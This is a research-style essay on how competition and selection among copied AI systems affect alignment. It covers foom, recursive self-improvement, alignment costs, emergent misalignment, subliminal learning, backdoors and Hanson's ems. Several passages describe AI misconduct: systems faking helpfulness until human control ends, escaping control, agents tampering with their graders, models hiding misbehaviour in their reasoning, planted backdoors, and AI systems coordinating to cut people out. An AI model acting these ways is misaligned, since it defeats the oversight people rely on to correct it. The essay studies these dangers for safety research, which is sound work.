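In *Foom Justifies AI Risk Efforts Now*, a 2017 post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson tied the urgency of AI risk research to "foom", his word for a scenario in which one small system becomes more powerful than the rest of the world combined within hours or months. Law, competition and social norms could not restrain such a system, so safety would depend on its initial design. Without foom, he argued, the methods that keep firms and governments in check could also deal with rogue AI, and most of the research could wait. He thought foom unlikely but was glad that some people were working on it.

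They also disagreed about whether changing values would be bad. Hanson expected values to keep changing under competition, as they always had, and didn't find that terrible. His example was ems who are only mildly upset at dying when many recent copies of them live on. Yudkowsky asked what would be good about a future in which almost nobody valued what people value now. A funder who shares Hanson's attitude has less reason to pay for lock-in, even if it is feasible.

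Yudkowsky also feared that many AI systems, growing together, would have no trouble coordinating to cut people out of their legal systems. If he was right, initial values matter even if progress is widely shared and no single small system wins. But his argument depends on AI systems being able to inspect one another's programs and trust what they find, which Assadi doubts.

### Evidence from AI that does AI research

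By 2026 AI was doing a good deal of AI research, so fast progress seems more plausible than it did in 2008. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gathers the strongest evidence. Researchers at the AI company Anthropic estimated that its Claude Mythos Preview model made them about four times as productive, though the paper gives reasons to think this estimate was too high. In a comparison of decisions about AI research, the same model beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. At OpenAI, the share of research computing power used to run coding models rose a hundredfold in six months.

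In August 2025, experts and experienced forecasters gave an 8–20% chance that effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better algorithms, would be growing three times as fast by 2029. In May 2026, Jack Clark of Anthropic made a bolder forecast, giving a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor unaided would exist by the end of 2028. The two forecasts are about different events, so the gap between their probabilities doesn't measure a change of opinion.

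*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates three claims: that AI helps with research, that better AI then helps more, and that the process can keep going without people. There is now plenty of evidence for the first claim, but it doesn't establish the other two. Faster coding, for instance, may not shorten a project waiting for an experiment to finish. According to *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (2026), agents now run whole studies, from the idea to the written paper, and make training and other processes more efficient, but it remains unclear how well existing self-improvement loops raise the efficiency of frontier research itself.

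Physical limits could also slow the loop. According to *From AGI to ASI* (2026), weak versions of it are arguably already running, but they may stall if researchers can't scale up how they evaluate results, and software can't speed up chip factories at will.

This evidence is mostly about speed, but Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed mainly about concentration. A fourfold productivity gain at one company gives it a decisive lead only if its rivals don't get similar gains and can't copy what it learns. Stronger evidence of concentration would be a leading developer pulling steadily further ahead as its own AI took over more of its research. Without such a lead, fast progress might shorten the time in which technical alignment can still decide the outcome, because it speeds up selection too.

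### How long a head start lasts

How long well-aligned systems can keep a majority under competition is a matter of simple arithmetic. Suppose that helpful and selfish systems grow in proportion to what they reinvest, and that the selfish ones reinvest everything. The alignment cost, c, is the share of growth that the helpful ones give up by serving people. If selfish systems grow at rate g, helpful ones grow at (1 − c)g, and the ratio of helpful to selfish systems after time t is:

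ratio(t) = ratio(0) × e^(−cgt)

Selfish systems double once every (ln 2)/g, so each of their doublings lowers the logarithm of the ratio by c × ln 2. The number of doublings before the two groups are equal is therefore:

doublings to parity = ln(ratio(0)) / (c × ln 2)

If helpful systems start with 99% of the population, the starting ratio is 99 to 1, and its logarithm is about 4.6.

| Alignment cost | Doublings to parity | Selfish systems double monthly | Selfish systems double every 15 years |
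|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 66 | 5.5 years | about 1,000 years |
| 1% | 663 | 55 years | about 10,000 years |

Doubling every 15 years is only a little faster than the recent growth of the world economy. At that pace, even alignment that substantially slowed the growth of helpful systems would leave centuries to build institutions or change course. If doubling took a month and alignment slowed growth by 10%, helpful systems would lose their majority in less time than many treaties take to negotiate.

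The alignment cost matters much more than the size of the head start. At a 10% cost, eliminating nine tenths of the selfish systems raises the starting ratio of aligned to selfish systems from 99:1 to 999:1, but adds only 33 doublings before parity. Halving the cost to 5% while keeping the 99:1 ratio adds 66. This favours technical work that lowers the alignment cost over work that only makes aligned systems more common at the start. Parity may also be too late a deadline. Selfish systems reach a tenth of the population after about 35 doublings, a little over halfway to parity, and that may be enough to cause serious trouble.

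In the fastest case, a population doubling monthly would run out of energy in this solar system before the two groups were equal, unless computers also became far more efficient. Sixty-six doublings multiply a population by about 10^20, but the Sun gives off only about 2 × 10^13 times as much energy as humanity now uses, or about 44 doublings.

But selection can continue after growth stops, because developers keep replacing old systems with new ones. In Lo and Zhao's model, each cycle of training and deployment replaces the whole population. A helpful system gives up a share c of everything it could spend on successors, including what it needs just to replace itself. The ratio of helpful systems to others is therefore multiplied by 1 − c each cycle, however fast the total population grows. If c is 10%, helpful systems lose a 99-to-1 majority in 44 cycles, or 11 to 44 years if each cycle takes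 three months to a year.

All these figures assume a constant cost, no retraining and no customers who pay extra for helpfulness. Lo and Zhao ask when helpful systems could survive competition without anyone controlling which systems run.

### When selection favours helping people

Lo and Zhao start from the fact that copies of one system share weaknesses. A flaw in a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training) or a failure in its data centre can disable thousands of copies at once. If people then prioritise restoring the copies that helped them, helping works like insurance. A lineage (all the systems that share the same inherited behaviour) that helps people gives up a small amount of resources in normal times and recovers better after a disaster.

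The insurance is valuable because growth compounds. Suppose shared failures happen in 2% of cycles, helping takes 10% of a copy's resources, and people never restore a selfish system. An entirely selfish lineage grows fastest until the first failure, which comes after 50 cycles on average and wipes it out. A lineage in which a fifth of the copies help gives up only 2% of its resources in a normal cycle, and it survives the failure. A mixed lineage therefore does better than a purely selfish one in the long run, even though it grows more slowly in almost every cycle.

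If people restore helpful systems after a failure but don't reward them otherwise, selection favours some helping only when:

p / c > (1 − p) × [(1 − s) + h_A / h_H] / (2s − 1)

Here p is the probability of a shared failure in each cycle, and c is again the alignment cost. People restore a helpful copy with probability s and a selfish one with probability 1 − s, so s is the accuracy of their targeting. The lineage's capacity to restore itself is h_A, and people's capacity to restore it is h_H.

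The left side is the value of the insurance, which rises when failures are common and helping takes few resources. The right side reduces this value because people sometimes restore selfish copies by mistake and because a lineage that can repair itself needs people less. Inaccurate targeting makes both problems worse, because it shrinks 2s − 1, the extra chance of rescue that a copy gains by helping. At s = 0.5 people choose at random, and no helping survives. Otherwise, the share of helpful behaviour that selection favours is the left side minus the right, within the limits of zero and one.

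The table uses these formulas with a failure in 2% of cycles.

| | Alignment cost 10% | Alignment cost 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured share of helpful behaviour under ideal conditions | 20% | 100% |
| Minimum targeting accuracy if AI cannot restore itself | 86% | 60% |
| Maximum self-sufficiency (h_A / h_H) with perfect targeting | 0.20 | 2.0 |

At the higher cost, the incentive to help disappears once AI systems have a fifth of people's capacity to restore AI systems, even if people always choose correctly. If people choose correctly only 90% of the time, it disappears once AI systems have about 6% of people's capacity. At a 1% cost, the incentive remains even when AI systems have much more of this capacity and people choose much less accurately.

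Rewards in normal times are simpler and more powerful. Suppose people add a reward worth a share B of a system's normal resources, with the same accuracy s. Selection then favours complete helpfulness if (2s − 1) × B is at least the cost c. With a 10% cost and a 15% reward, people would need to choose correctly about 83% of the time. This condition doesn't depend on disasters or on AI being unable to repair itself, but somebody has to keep providing the reward.

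The insurance argument assumes that copies in a lineage decide independently whether to help. This assumption is weak because copies of one model often behave alike. If they all did the same thing in each cycle, mixing would bring no advantage, and selection would favour either complete helpfulness or complete selfishness. With a 10% cost, failures in 2% of cycles and no self-repair, the same growth formula then favours helpfulness only if targeting accuracy is above about 99.4%. Real copies fall somewhere between independent and identical behaviour, since they share weights but work from different prompts on different tasks.

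### Enough help to survive

Selection could preserve some concern for people, and the human population could still die out. Lo and Zhao assume that helpful AI activity raises human population growth, that selfish activity lowers it, and that both effects get stronger as AI becomes more abundant relative to people. If the two effects are equally strong and eventually far outweigh everything else that affects population growth, at least half of AI activity has to be helpful for people to survive. The 20% in the table would then be far too low.

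This happens only if AI can keep growing without human help. If AI systems can't restore themselves at all, a shrinking human population restores fewer of them, so each failure reduces their numbers more and people recover. AI's dependence on people therefore gives people some protection, even from AI systems that aren't very helpful.

In between, chance can decide the outcome. Lo and Zhao ran 1,000 simulations from the same starting state, varying only when failures struck. Within ten human generations, human growth pushed helpfulness above the level people needed in 52% of the runs. In one of these, five failures in the first human generation held AI back long enough for this to happen. In another run, with only one early failure, AI grew too fast and the human population declined toward zero.

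The thresholds are theoretical, as Lo and Zhao acknowledge, because nobody has good estimates of the failure rate, the accuracy of targeting or AI's effect on human population growth. They are more useful for showing which changes would stop technical alignment from deciding the outcome than for predicting when that will happen.

### How the incentive disappears

One such change is investment in self-repair. A lineage can spend resources on helping people, so that they support it after a failure, or on its own backups and repair systems. Selection favours helping as long as a unit of resources spent on it produces more recovery than a unit spent on self-repair. Once self-repair produces more, the favoured amount of helping drops straight to zero. A funder watching for a gradual decline could therefore miss that the threshold is near.

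A growing AI population can have the same effect with no new technology. If people can restore only a fixed number of systems, each system's expected share of that help falls as the population grows, so its ability to repair itself matters more. This applies to help such as spare computers or engineers' time, but not to a software patch, which can repair a million copies as easily as one.

Human behaviour can also remove the incentive for systems to help. Checking which systems have really helped, and directing support to them, takes effort, while everybody benefits from the resulting helpfulness. Targeting is then a public good, and people who leave the work to others do better than those who share it. Lo and Zhao model this as natural selection among people, which would take many human generations. Firms could stop checking much sooner, because a cloud provider saves money by restoring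 any paying customer's system without checking whether it has helped. If enough providers do this, support is no longer targeted accurately enough for systems to gain by helping.

Private benefits can prevent that collapse if enough people already take part. If people who target get some of the benefits themselves, such as better service from the systems they support, more targeting makes AI more helpful, which makes targeting more worthwhile. Below a critical level of participation, targeting declines, which makes AI less helpful and targeting less worthwhile. A scheme that would sustain itself at full size might therefore fail if it starts small.

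### After human control ends

For now, people don't have to rely on insurance, because they decide which systems run. Lo and Zhao represent this control as a penalty that cuts the number of copies a system leaves if people judge it selfish. The penalty can be too weak or too harsh. Suppose people misjudge systems 10% of the time, and a system leaves 10% fewer copies if it is really helpful, 15% fewer if it fakes helpfulness, and 20% fewer if it escapes control. Real helpfulness then wins only if the penalty removes between about 12% and 56% of the copies of a system judged selfish. Below that range, selfish systems still leave more copies. Above it, the helpful systems that people misjudge lose so many copies that faking does better, and the population looks well aligned until the controls end.

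Suppose instead that control works and nearly every system is helpful when control ends. If people then support helpful and selfish systems equally, a 5% alignment cost cuts the ratio of fully helpful to fully selfish systems to about 8% of its starting value over 50 AI cycles, which Lo and Zhao treat as one human generation. A 99-to-1 majority would fall to less than 8 to 1 in that time, and helpful systems would become a minority before the end of the next generation.

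Erosion is slower if people keep favouring helpful systems, but not strongly enough to sustain full helpfulness. In three simulated cases, the average share of helpful behaviour was still at least 87% over the first human generation after control ended, although it was heading for 48%, 38% and 20%. The population typically took 12 to 45 human generations to get close to those levels. This slow decline gives people time to correct their mistakes, but it also means that good behaviour in the first decades after control ends would be poor evidence that the incentives are right.

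The case for technical alignment is stronger here than the erosion suggests. Selection can only multiply types that exist. If developers never build a helpful system that can compete, incentives won't produce one unless new variation happens to supply it. If every system is fairly helpful when control ends, selection can make the population only as unhelpful as the least helpful of them, until somebody builds a less helpful one. Technical work can also make the condition for helpfulness easier to meet, by lowering the alignment cost and improving the tests people use to decide which systems to support.

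In this model, technical work can't make its own results last. If selfish systems exist and grow faster than helpful ones, they eventually win from any starting ratio, and starting with more helpful systems only delays this. Somebody therefore has to set up the rewards, or the arrangements for restoring helpful systems, and make sure people keep paying for them.

If incentives that favour helpful systems are in place before people lose control over which systems run, helpful systems never lose their majority to a period of unfavourable selection. If the incentives come later, helpful systems have to recover from whatever share they have left, and the longer the delay, the longer that takes. Nobody knows when people will lose control, and an intelligence explosion could bring that date forward by decades. Institutional research that takes ten years to produce a working scheme would have to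 start at least ten years before the loss of control, while most of the visible problems with AI are still technical.

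## Technical work that changes what selection favours

A filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a nerve agent may prevent a disaster, but it has almost no effect on which systems multiply. A training method that made honest systems as cheap to run as dishonest ones would directly affect which systems multiply. Both count as technical alignment, but a funder worried about selection among copied minds should value them very differently.

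In Lo and Zhao's model, rewards have to be large enough and well enough targeted to cover the alignment cost. Engineers can lower that cost, and they can improve the targeting by making a system's values easier to see. They can also work on inheritance. The model takes as given that lineages pass on their behaviour as faithfully as their designers arrange.

### The cost of aiming and the cost of the goal

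Alignment creates a competitive disadvantage in two ways. First, getting a system to pursue a chosen goal at all takes extra work and makes the system less capable. Second, the goal itself can rule out profitable actions. For example, a perfectly aligned system that never lies to customers still loses the sales that a lie would have won.

The EA Forum's *alignment tax* entry describes two responses to such costs, both credited to Paul Christiano. People can persuade or coordinate developers to pay the tax, or researchers can reduce it, for example by making existing algorithms easier to align. Most work on reducing it has been about aiming, with some success. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) reviews the history. When OpenAI trained its InstructGPT model on human feedback, the model got worse at some standard language tests, but mixing in some of its original type of training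 greatly reduced the decline. A later study found that training on human feedback made small models somewhat less capable but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network).

The problem came back with reasoning models, which write out many steps before they answer. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) cites evidence that safety training can disrupt those steps. One remedy it describes is to freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning and apply safety training only to the others.

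A cheaper approach is to start during pretraining. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only what the training text contained about AI. For one model, about 1% of the text consisted of synthetic documents in which AI systems behave well when the stakes are high. They then gave each model scenarios with two possible actions, one of them misaligned but useful for gaining resources or avoiding shutdown. The ordinary model chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the model trained with the extra documents chose it 9% of the time. On questions from sources that the documents didn't cover, the rate fell from 40% to 6%. Most of the benefit remained when the documents appeared only in the last tenth of training, so a developer could add them when a model is nearly finished. Average scores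 on seven capability tests fell by at most four percentage points.

However, a four-point drop on a test does not mean a 4% loss of growth. A firm might never notice the difference, or it might lose a large customer to a slightly better rival. Canale suggests a more useful unit, the extra training compute a developer would need to recover the lost ability at the same level of safety. Few studies report losses this way.

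It also matters how the cost changes as models grow. Canale models the effort needed to hold a risk r at a fixed level as

B_r(N) = a_r × N^(α_r)

where N is the size of the model, a_r is a constant and the exponent α_r shows how fast the effort grows. If the budget for alignment grows in proportion to N, an exponent below 1 means that the risk takes up a shrinking share of it. For one defence against adversarial attacks on text classifiers, Canale estimates an exponent of 0.60. A model ten times as large then needs about four times the effort, so the share falls to 40% of what it was. For correcting false answers in models of 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, the exponent was about zero. For sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) it was 0.89, too close to 1 to call.

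These numbers are encouraging, but it is easy to read too much into them. Canale proves that the fastest-growing of the risks a developer corrects eventually dominates the total, so one exponent above 1 would eventually outweigh any number of lower ones. If total effort is a sum of such curves, estimates from small models are also too low for large ones. Canale makes no claim about the most advanced models.

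Better engineering can't eliminate the growth a system loses by pursuing its goal. The alignment cost in Lo and Zhao's model is a loss of this kind, because it comes from providing a service to people, such as public health work. Engineers can reduce the resources that service takes, but not to zero. Suppose aiming a system at its goal reduces growth by 4% and pursuing the goal reduces it by 6%. Eliminating the loss from aiming would delay the point at which selfish systems catch up from 66 doublings to about 110, and further work on aiming would not delay it any more.

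Competitors have no reason to reject a method for aiming a system at a chosen goal if the method has no drawbacks, and they lose out if they reject one that improves performance. No treaty or regulator has to enforce the use of such a method, so this kind of progress is unusually durable. But competitors can use the same method to pursue a different goal. Better aiming therefore protects against rivals who would build selfish systems through carelessness, but does little about rivals who want their systems to expand as fast as possible.

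The exception is work on goals that are hard to state or measure. Developers can already aim systems at profit and clicks without much difficulty because these are easy to measure, but what is good for a person is much harder to measure. Methods that learn such goals from people's behaviour, as cooperative inverse reinforcement learning tries to do, reduce the disadvantage this creates for systems meant to benefit people relative to selfish ones.

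### Values that survive fine-tuning

An exact copy of a model has the same values, but firms often change a model before they deploy it. They fine-tune it by training it further on a narrow set of examples, or distil it by training another model on its outputs. Selection can spread aligned values only if they survive these changes.

In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on programming tasks answered with insecure code, which the user hadn't asked for and wasn't warned about. The model then sometimes gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including praise for Nazis and dangerous medical advice. This effect, called emergent misalignment, didn't appear in models trained on secure code. Its size depends heavily on the questions. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight questions selected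 for their interesting answers and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then tried 12 open models. Only two showed the effect in both training runs. Both had more than 200 billion parameters, which is worrying because firms most want to adapt and copy large, capable models. More encouragingly, models usually learned the task before they became misaligned, so in five of the seven affected runs, stopping early avoided the problem and kept at least 90% of the new skill. The other two runs kept 75% and 87%.

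However, a model can pass the usual tests and still misbehave on other prompts. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, examined three common repairs. The first was to mix harmless data into the training. After training on one part insecure code and four parts harmless conversation, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to ordinary questions less than 0.4% of the time, but the rate was 22.3% when it was asked to format its answers as Python code. The second was to train the model on harmless conversations afterwards, and even 10,000 of them didn't remove the effect. The third was to tell the model during training that the bad behaviour was acceptable in that setting, so that the behaviour wouldn't spread to others. This worked on standard tests, but prompts that resembled the permission could trigger misbehaviour, even when they meant the opposite.

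The repairs still lowered the rate of bad behaviour when the trigger was present. Early stopping may have a similar weakness. When Schreiber and Goldstein used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour, one early-stopped model resisted them about as well as its counterpart trained on secure code, while another behaved like the fully trained version.

A single misalignment score can also hide changes in particular behaviours. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and sycophancy. Models with almost the same overall rate of misalignment could differ greatly in which behaviours had become worse. A developer who checks only the overall rate could therefore release a descendant without noticing that it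 has become more deceptive and less abusive. Domingues and colleagues trained each model only once on each dataset, so some of the differences may be due to chance.

### Traits that pass through distillation

Distillation can also pass on traits through data that seems unrelated to them. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes and repeats a 2025 experiment by Cloud and colleagues in which a "teacher" model is told to love cats and then continues lists of random-looking numbers. The experimenters discard any output that contains something other than numbers and fine-tune a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes answers that it loves cats. Cloud and colleagues found that misaligned behaviour can pass between models in the same way, and they called the effect subliminal learning.

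Nief and colleagues doubt that it is a reliable channel. They found it only with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on and leaves the original weights unchanged, and it disappeared when they trained all the weights. It also depended on context. In one case, wolves appeared in 8.9% of a student model's answers before training and 50.4% afterwards, but in only 12.9% when the test omitted the system prompt used in training.

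Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*, give a reason to remain cautious even when a trait fails to transfer. They searched for the system prompt that would make a model most likely to produce a given set of numbers. In theory, no other prompt makes the numbers as likely as the teacher's own does. In practice, their method found a prompt that named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. It also worked on some data that had failed to change the student, and small changes to the student's training then made the trait transfer. The numbers therefore contain the trait whether or not a particular student picks it up, and a developer who adopts a new training method could transfer it by accident.

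Traits that developers want may be harder to pass on. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (2026), which tested 32 models, concludes that distillation and other late training may systematically weaken safety. Changes to the training method can fix some of this. Liu, Dong and Fan (2026), in *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift*, added a constraint to the student model's training that cut the transfer of malicious responses from 29.55% to 6.45%, with little loss of accuracy on the main task.

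Small losses also add up over generations. If each successor keeps 99% of some good behaviour, it looks fine next to its parent, but only about 61% is left after 50 generations. *SAHOO* (2026), a method for monitoring AI systems that improve themselves, therefore compares each version with the original model instead of the previous one.

Faithful inheritance protects a lineage from producing its own selfish mutants, whatever its competitors do. It doesn't help that lineage grow, and it preserves selfish values just as well as good ones. A competitor that doesn't check for drift also saves the cost of checking. If the weights are public, or a developer sells fine-tuning as a service, a competitor can start from the aligned model and remove the values it doesn't want. Canale cites a study in which ten harmful examples were enough to strip the safeguards from GPT-3.5 Turbo. Inheritance research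 is therefore most useful for models whose developers control who may modify them, unless somebody finds a way to make good values hard to train out.

### Making values legible

People and AI systems can reward good values, or make deals that depend on them, only if they can tell who has them. Lo and Zhao compare their condition for rewards to Hamilton's rule in biology, under which a tendency to help relatives spreads if the benefit, multiplied by relatedness, exceeds the cost. In their condition, the accuracy of targeting takes the place of relatedness. With a 10% alignment cost, people who judge systems correctly 60% of the time would have to offer a reward worth half of a system's normal resources, while people who judge correctly 90% of the time would have to offer only an eighth.

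People usually judge a system by testing its behaviour, which favours systems that look good over systems that are good. Lo and Zhao describe an evaluation at OpenAI in 2026 in which roughly 1,200 agents spent much of their effort understanding, fooling or tampering with the system that graded them.

Eicher (2026), in *Simulating the Evolution of Alignment and Values in Machine Intelligence*, simulated what happens when developers repeatedly select models by such tests. Each model holds a set of beliefs, and each belief has a true value and a test score. Eicher calls a belief deceptive if it scores well but does harm. If ρ is the correlation between scores and true values, the share of deceptive beliefs before any selection is:

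1/4 − arcsin(ρ) / (2π)

This is 25% for a test that reveals nothing and about 10% for a good test with a correlation of 0.8. Selection can then make things worse. When 10% of the available beliefs came from a harmful group that scored as well as the best ones, deceptive beliefs made up 32% of the final population on average. Selecting harder on the same test made little difference. Deception fell significantly without a drop in test scores only when Eicher let models mutate, kept revising the questions and improved the evaluators over time. The simulation probably exaggerates the danger, because its harmful beliefs have no consequences outside the test, whereas a real customer might notice the harm and leave.

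Interpretability research tries to avoid this problem by examining a model's internal workings. As of late 2026, researchers can often find a particular trait once they know what to look for. Canale cites work showing that a single direction in a model's internal activity controls whether it refuses a request. Schreiber and Goldstein describe a method that detects emergent misalignment from how the weights change during training, without querying the model, though the evidence comes from 7-billion-parameter models. Other methods can reduce the misalignment, but they require researchers to build a separate tool for each model and interpret what it finds.

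Finding a trait that nobody has named is much harder. Canale planted a backdoor, meaning bad behaviour that appears only after a secret trigger, in models of five sizes. When the trigger was known, 128 to 256 training examples removed the backdoor. Without that knowledge, general safety training failed to remove it at four of the five sizes. Domingues and colleagues wrote in November 2026 that researchers still disagree about why narrow training changes a model so broadly. A trading partner would want to know everything important that a system values, which these methods can't yet reveal.

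If outsiders could inspect a system's alignment, a competitor might refuse inspection. Refusing would hurt it only if customers and partners treated refusal as a bad sign. They would have good reason to, since a developer with a well-aligned system would usually want to prove it. But some refusals would be innocent, because inspection can expose trade secrets, and buyers may not ask for inspection if the price is low enough. A competitor could also accept inspection and train its system to pass, much as models penalised for revealing misbehaviour in their written reasoning learned to hide it. Making alignment easier to inspect therefore needs an institution behind it more than making alignment cheaper does. Without accurate inspection, though, that institution would often reward the wrong systems.

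### What moves up and down

A funder who takes copy-selection seriously should give high priority to alignment pretraining and similar methods that need little extra compute and barely slow growth, provided that researchers test them on larger models and measure both effects. These methods can spread without enforcement. Research on learning goals that are hard to measure also deserves higher priority, because it helps good systems more than selfish ones.

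Research on how outsiders can inspect models should also get higher priority, especially methods that work on a closed model and still work when the model has been trained to defeat them. This research is less valuable than research on cheap ways to aim models if nobody acts on what inspectors find, but possibly much more valuable if large buyers or governments do. An interpretability project that only helps a model's developer debug it would keep roughly its current priority.

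Safety tests should cover a model's descendants, because testing the original release gives little evidence about a version that a bank has fine-tuned or a smaller model that a rival has distilled. Funders should move money from fixed benchmarks to tests that try many contexts and compare each version with the original, since developers who select on a fixed benchmark may end up favouring models that are good at passing it.

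Patches for individual jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) become a lower priority, as do safety methods that sharply reduce performance. Both may prevent serious harm this year, and firms have their own reasons to pay for many of them. But a patch rarely changes which systems spread, and a method that sharply reduces performance can slow the spread of the systems that use it.

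## What the economics of copied minds can tell a decision maker

If alignment reduces an AI worker's output by 5% or 10%, how much that matters depends on how strongly copies compete. Suppose the worker produces $10 of value an hour and costs $2 an hour to run. If alignment reduces its output by a tenth, its owner makes $7 an hour instead of $8 and may not mind. But if competition has pushed the price of the same work down to $2.10, losing a tenth leaves $1.89, which is less than the running cost, and the owner switches the worker off. Economists can estimate which of these markets cheap copying would create. Robin Hanson has done so in the most detail, for a world of emulated people.

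### One assumption and standard economics

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) assumes one new technology, cheap emulations of human brains ("ems"), and works out its consequences using theories that economists and other scientists already accept. In this scenario, anyone who holds an em's file can copy it and run it faster or slower, but nobody understands brains well enough to redesign one beyond a limited set of tweaks. Where theory doesn't determine a number, Hanson picks the most likely or the simplest value. He usually assumes competitive markets with little regulation.

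The result is a baseline account of what happens if nobody intervenes. Readers who expect intervention can change one assumption and see what follows. Hanson briefly does this for laws against copying, stronger global governance and faster progress in AI.

### From cheap copies to a doubling every month

Hanson first derived the effect on wages in *If Uploads Come First* (1994), using the example of an uploaded contract lawyer. She doesn't care whether more minds like hers exist, but when somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if the copy could earn enough for a life worth living. When wages are well above that minimum, a copy can borrow the price of its own computer, repay the loan and still be glad to exist, so lenders have a reason to fund it. Each copy adds to the supply of contract lawyers and lowers their wage. Copying stops only when the wage reaches the lowest that any capable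 upload will accept, and by then a large fraction of contract lawyers may be copies of one person.

By 2016 Hanson had estimated that almost all wages would fall to within about four times the cost of an em's hardware and utilities once a thousand people had been scanned and a thousand useful tweaks existed. Bryan Caplan, an economist at the same university and one of Hanson's sharpest critics, accepts the basic result. He wrote on Econlib that he and Hanson nearly agreed on the outcome, in which intelligent machines would vastly outnumber people and earn only their subsistence, while people continued to consume far more than that.

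Low wages make selection severe. A human employee who is 5% less productive than a colleague might earn 5% less. But copies of one em can fill every post, and they bid up the rent on computers until a rival that produces 5% less per computer can't afford it. Hanson expects most wages to go to the thousand most productive "clans", each consisting of all the copies of one original.

Selection also acts on what ems want. Lenders look for capable people who value life even when it is hard, because they are the most likely to repay, which makes selection faster than blind evolution. Selection doesn't favour copying for its own sake, because an em that copies itself recklessly has many poor descendants and loses out in the long run to one that invests well. Hanson thought the most extreme values among the first few uploads would soon dominate, so the choice of those first minds would matter a great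 deal. He thought further change would then depend on how far values drift with age and circumstances.

Clans then take over much of what families and firms do now. Copies share a history and know each other's weaknesses, so Hanson expects them to trust one another more than identical twins do. A clan can borrow as a unit, accept liability for its members and negotiate their wages. If one copy defaults on a loan, lenders can refuse to lend to the others, which gives the clan a reason to keep its members honest.

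The economy also grows faster, because factories can now make workers. A common textbook formula shows why that matters:

output = A × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here K is machines and other capital, L is labour and A is the level of technology. Doubling capital alone raises output by 26%. Doubling capital and labour together doubles output, which can pay for the next doubling.

Hanson estimated the pace of economic growth in two ways, both of which Caplan quotes in a 2016 Econlib review. He first considered a 3D printer that could make about half its own parts in three days. If the other half took as long, the printer could copy itself in a week, and if the other half took ten times as long, in five weeks. For the second estimate, he assumed that growth will speed up by about as much as it did with farming and industry, which gives a doubling time of a week to a month. He settled on a month, compared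 with about 15 years today.

Caplan called this the book's craziest claim. He argued that zoning rules, scarce resources or any task that ems do badly could hold growth back, and said he would be amazed if ems even doubled today's growth rate. Hanson replied in *Caplan on Age of Em*, a post on Overcoming Bias, that the same reasoning would have ruled out the earlier jumps in growth, and that a city or nation able to dominate the world by removing an obstacle would probably remove it.

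Hanson is right that obstacles can fall, but Caplan has the stronger argument about the number. A printer is a poor stand-in for an economy that also needs mines, power stations and chip factories. If production needs every input in fixed proportions, output grows only as fast as the slowest-growing input. The economist Luis Garicano similarly argues about AI, in an interview with Yascha Mounk, that clinical trials still take years however many cancer drugs it invents. However, Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, reports the economist Anton Korinek's warning that fully automating AI research could set off a growth explosion within three years.

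The time available for alignment work depends heavily on how fast selfish systems multiply. If they doubled every month, helpful systems whose growth rate was 10% lower because of alignment would lose a 99-to-1 majority in five and a half years. That would take 330 years if selfish systems doubled every five years instead. A one-month doubling time is best treated as a fast case to prepare for, not as a central forecast.

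### Copies that sacrifice themselves for the group

Hanson's ems cooperate within clans but remain individuals who make deals. Shulman (2010) argues in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* that selection would go further and favor superorganisms, which are groups of related emulations whose members will each sacrifice themselves for the group's aims.

A superorganism's advantage comes mostly from its members' willingness to be deleted. An employer could save an em when it is rested and alert, start a copy from that file for each short task and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thinks this might increase output severalfold on tasks that take less than an hour. The employer could also teach thousands of copies by different methods, keep the best and delete the rest. An em that cares mainly about its own survival would try to escape.

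Some people may already hold views that would let them accept the deaths of individual copies of themselves. Shulman cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted, or leaned toward, the view that you survive if a machine destroys your body and builds a functionally identical one elsewhere. A soldier willing to die for her country once might be willing to do it a hundred million times if other copies could carry on her life. Once wages are close to the cost of hardware, even a modest advantage would let lineages of such copies outbid everyone else for computers, and a country that banned them would fall behind one that didn't.

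Human values could suffer if competition forced groups to adopt risky changes to their own minds, until nothing that earlier people valued was left. They could also suffer if one group took over. That group could staff its entire army, police force and civil service with copies of a single loyal official, regularly reset like the AGI in MacAskill's example. The copies could enforce either a liberal constitution or a permanent tyranny.

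But the same methods could help rivals keep an agreement. Each side would contribute copies of its own people to a joint inspection team, which would run inside software that all sides could check. The inspectors could send only short, public messages, and regular resets would erase any secrets they had learned. This partly avoids the problem that made Assadi doubt agreements between AI systems, because each side needs to trust only its own copies and the software around them, and doesn't have to read the other's minds.

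Shulman concludes that superorganisms would make a singleton easier to form, which would raise the risk of a bad singleton and lower the risk of unrestrained competition. Shulman advises selecting, testing and cultivating the first emulations carefully, so that the groups that grow from them preserve decent values. In this report's terms, that is technical alignment done early enough to shape later institutions.

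### Hanson's reply

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a 2011 post on Overcoming Bias, that property, contracts and trade could deliver most of these gains more cheaply than devotion to a group. An em can agree before its creation that its life will end when it can no longer earn enough to support itself. Ems need property rights anyway to protect them from other lineages, and applying the same rights among copies of one em costs little more.

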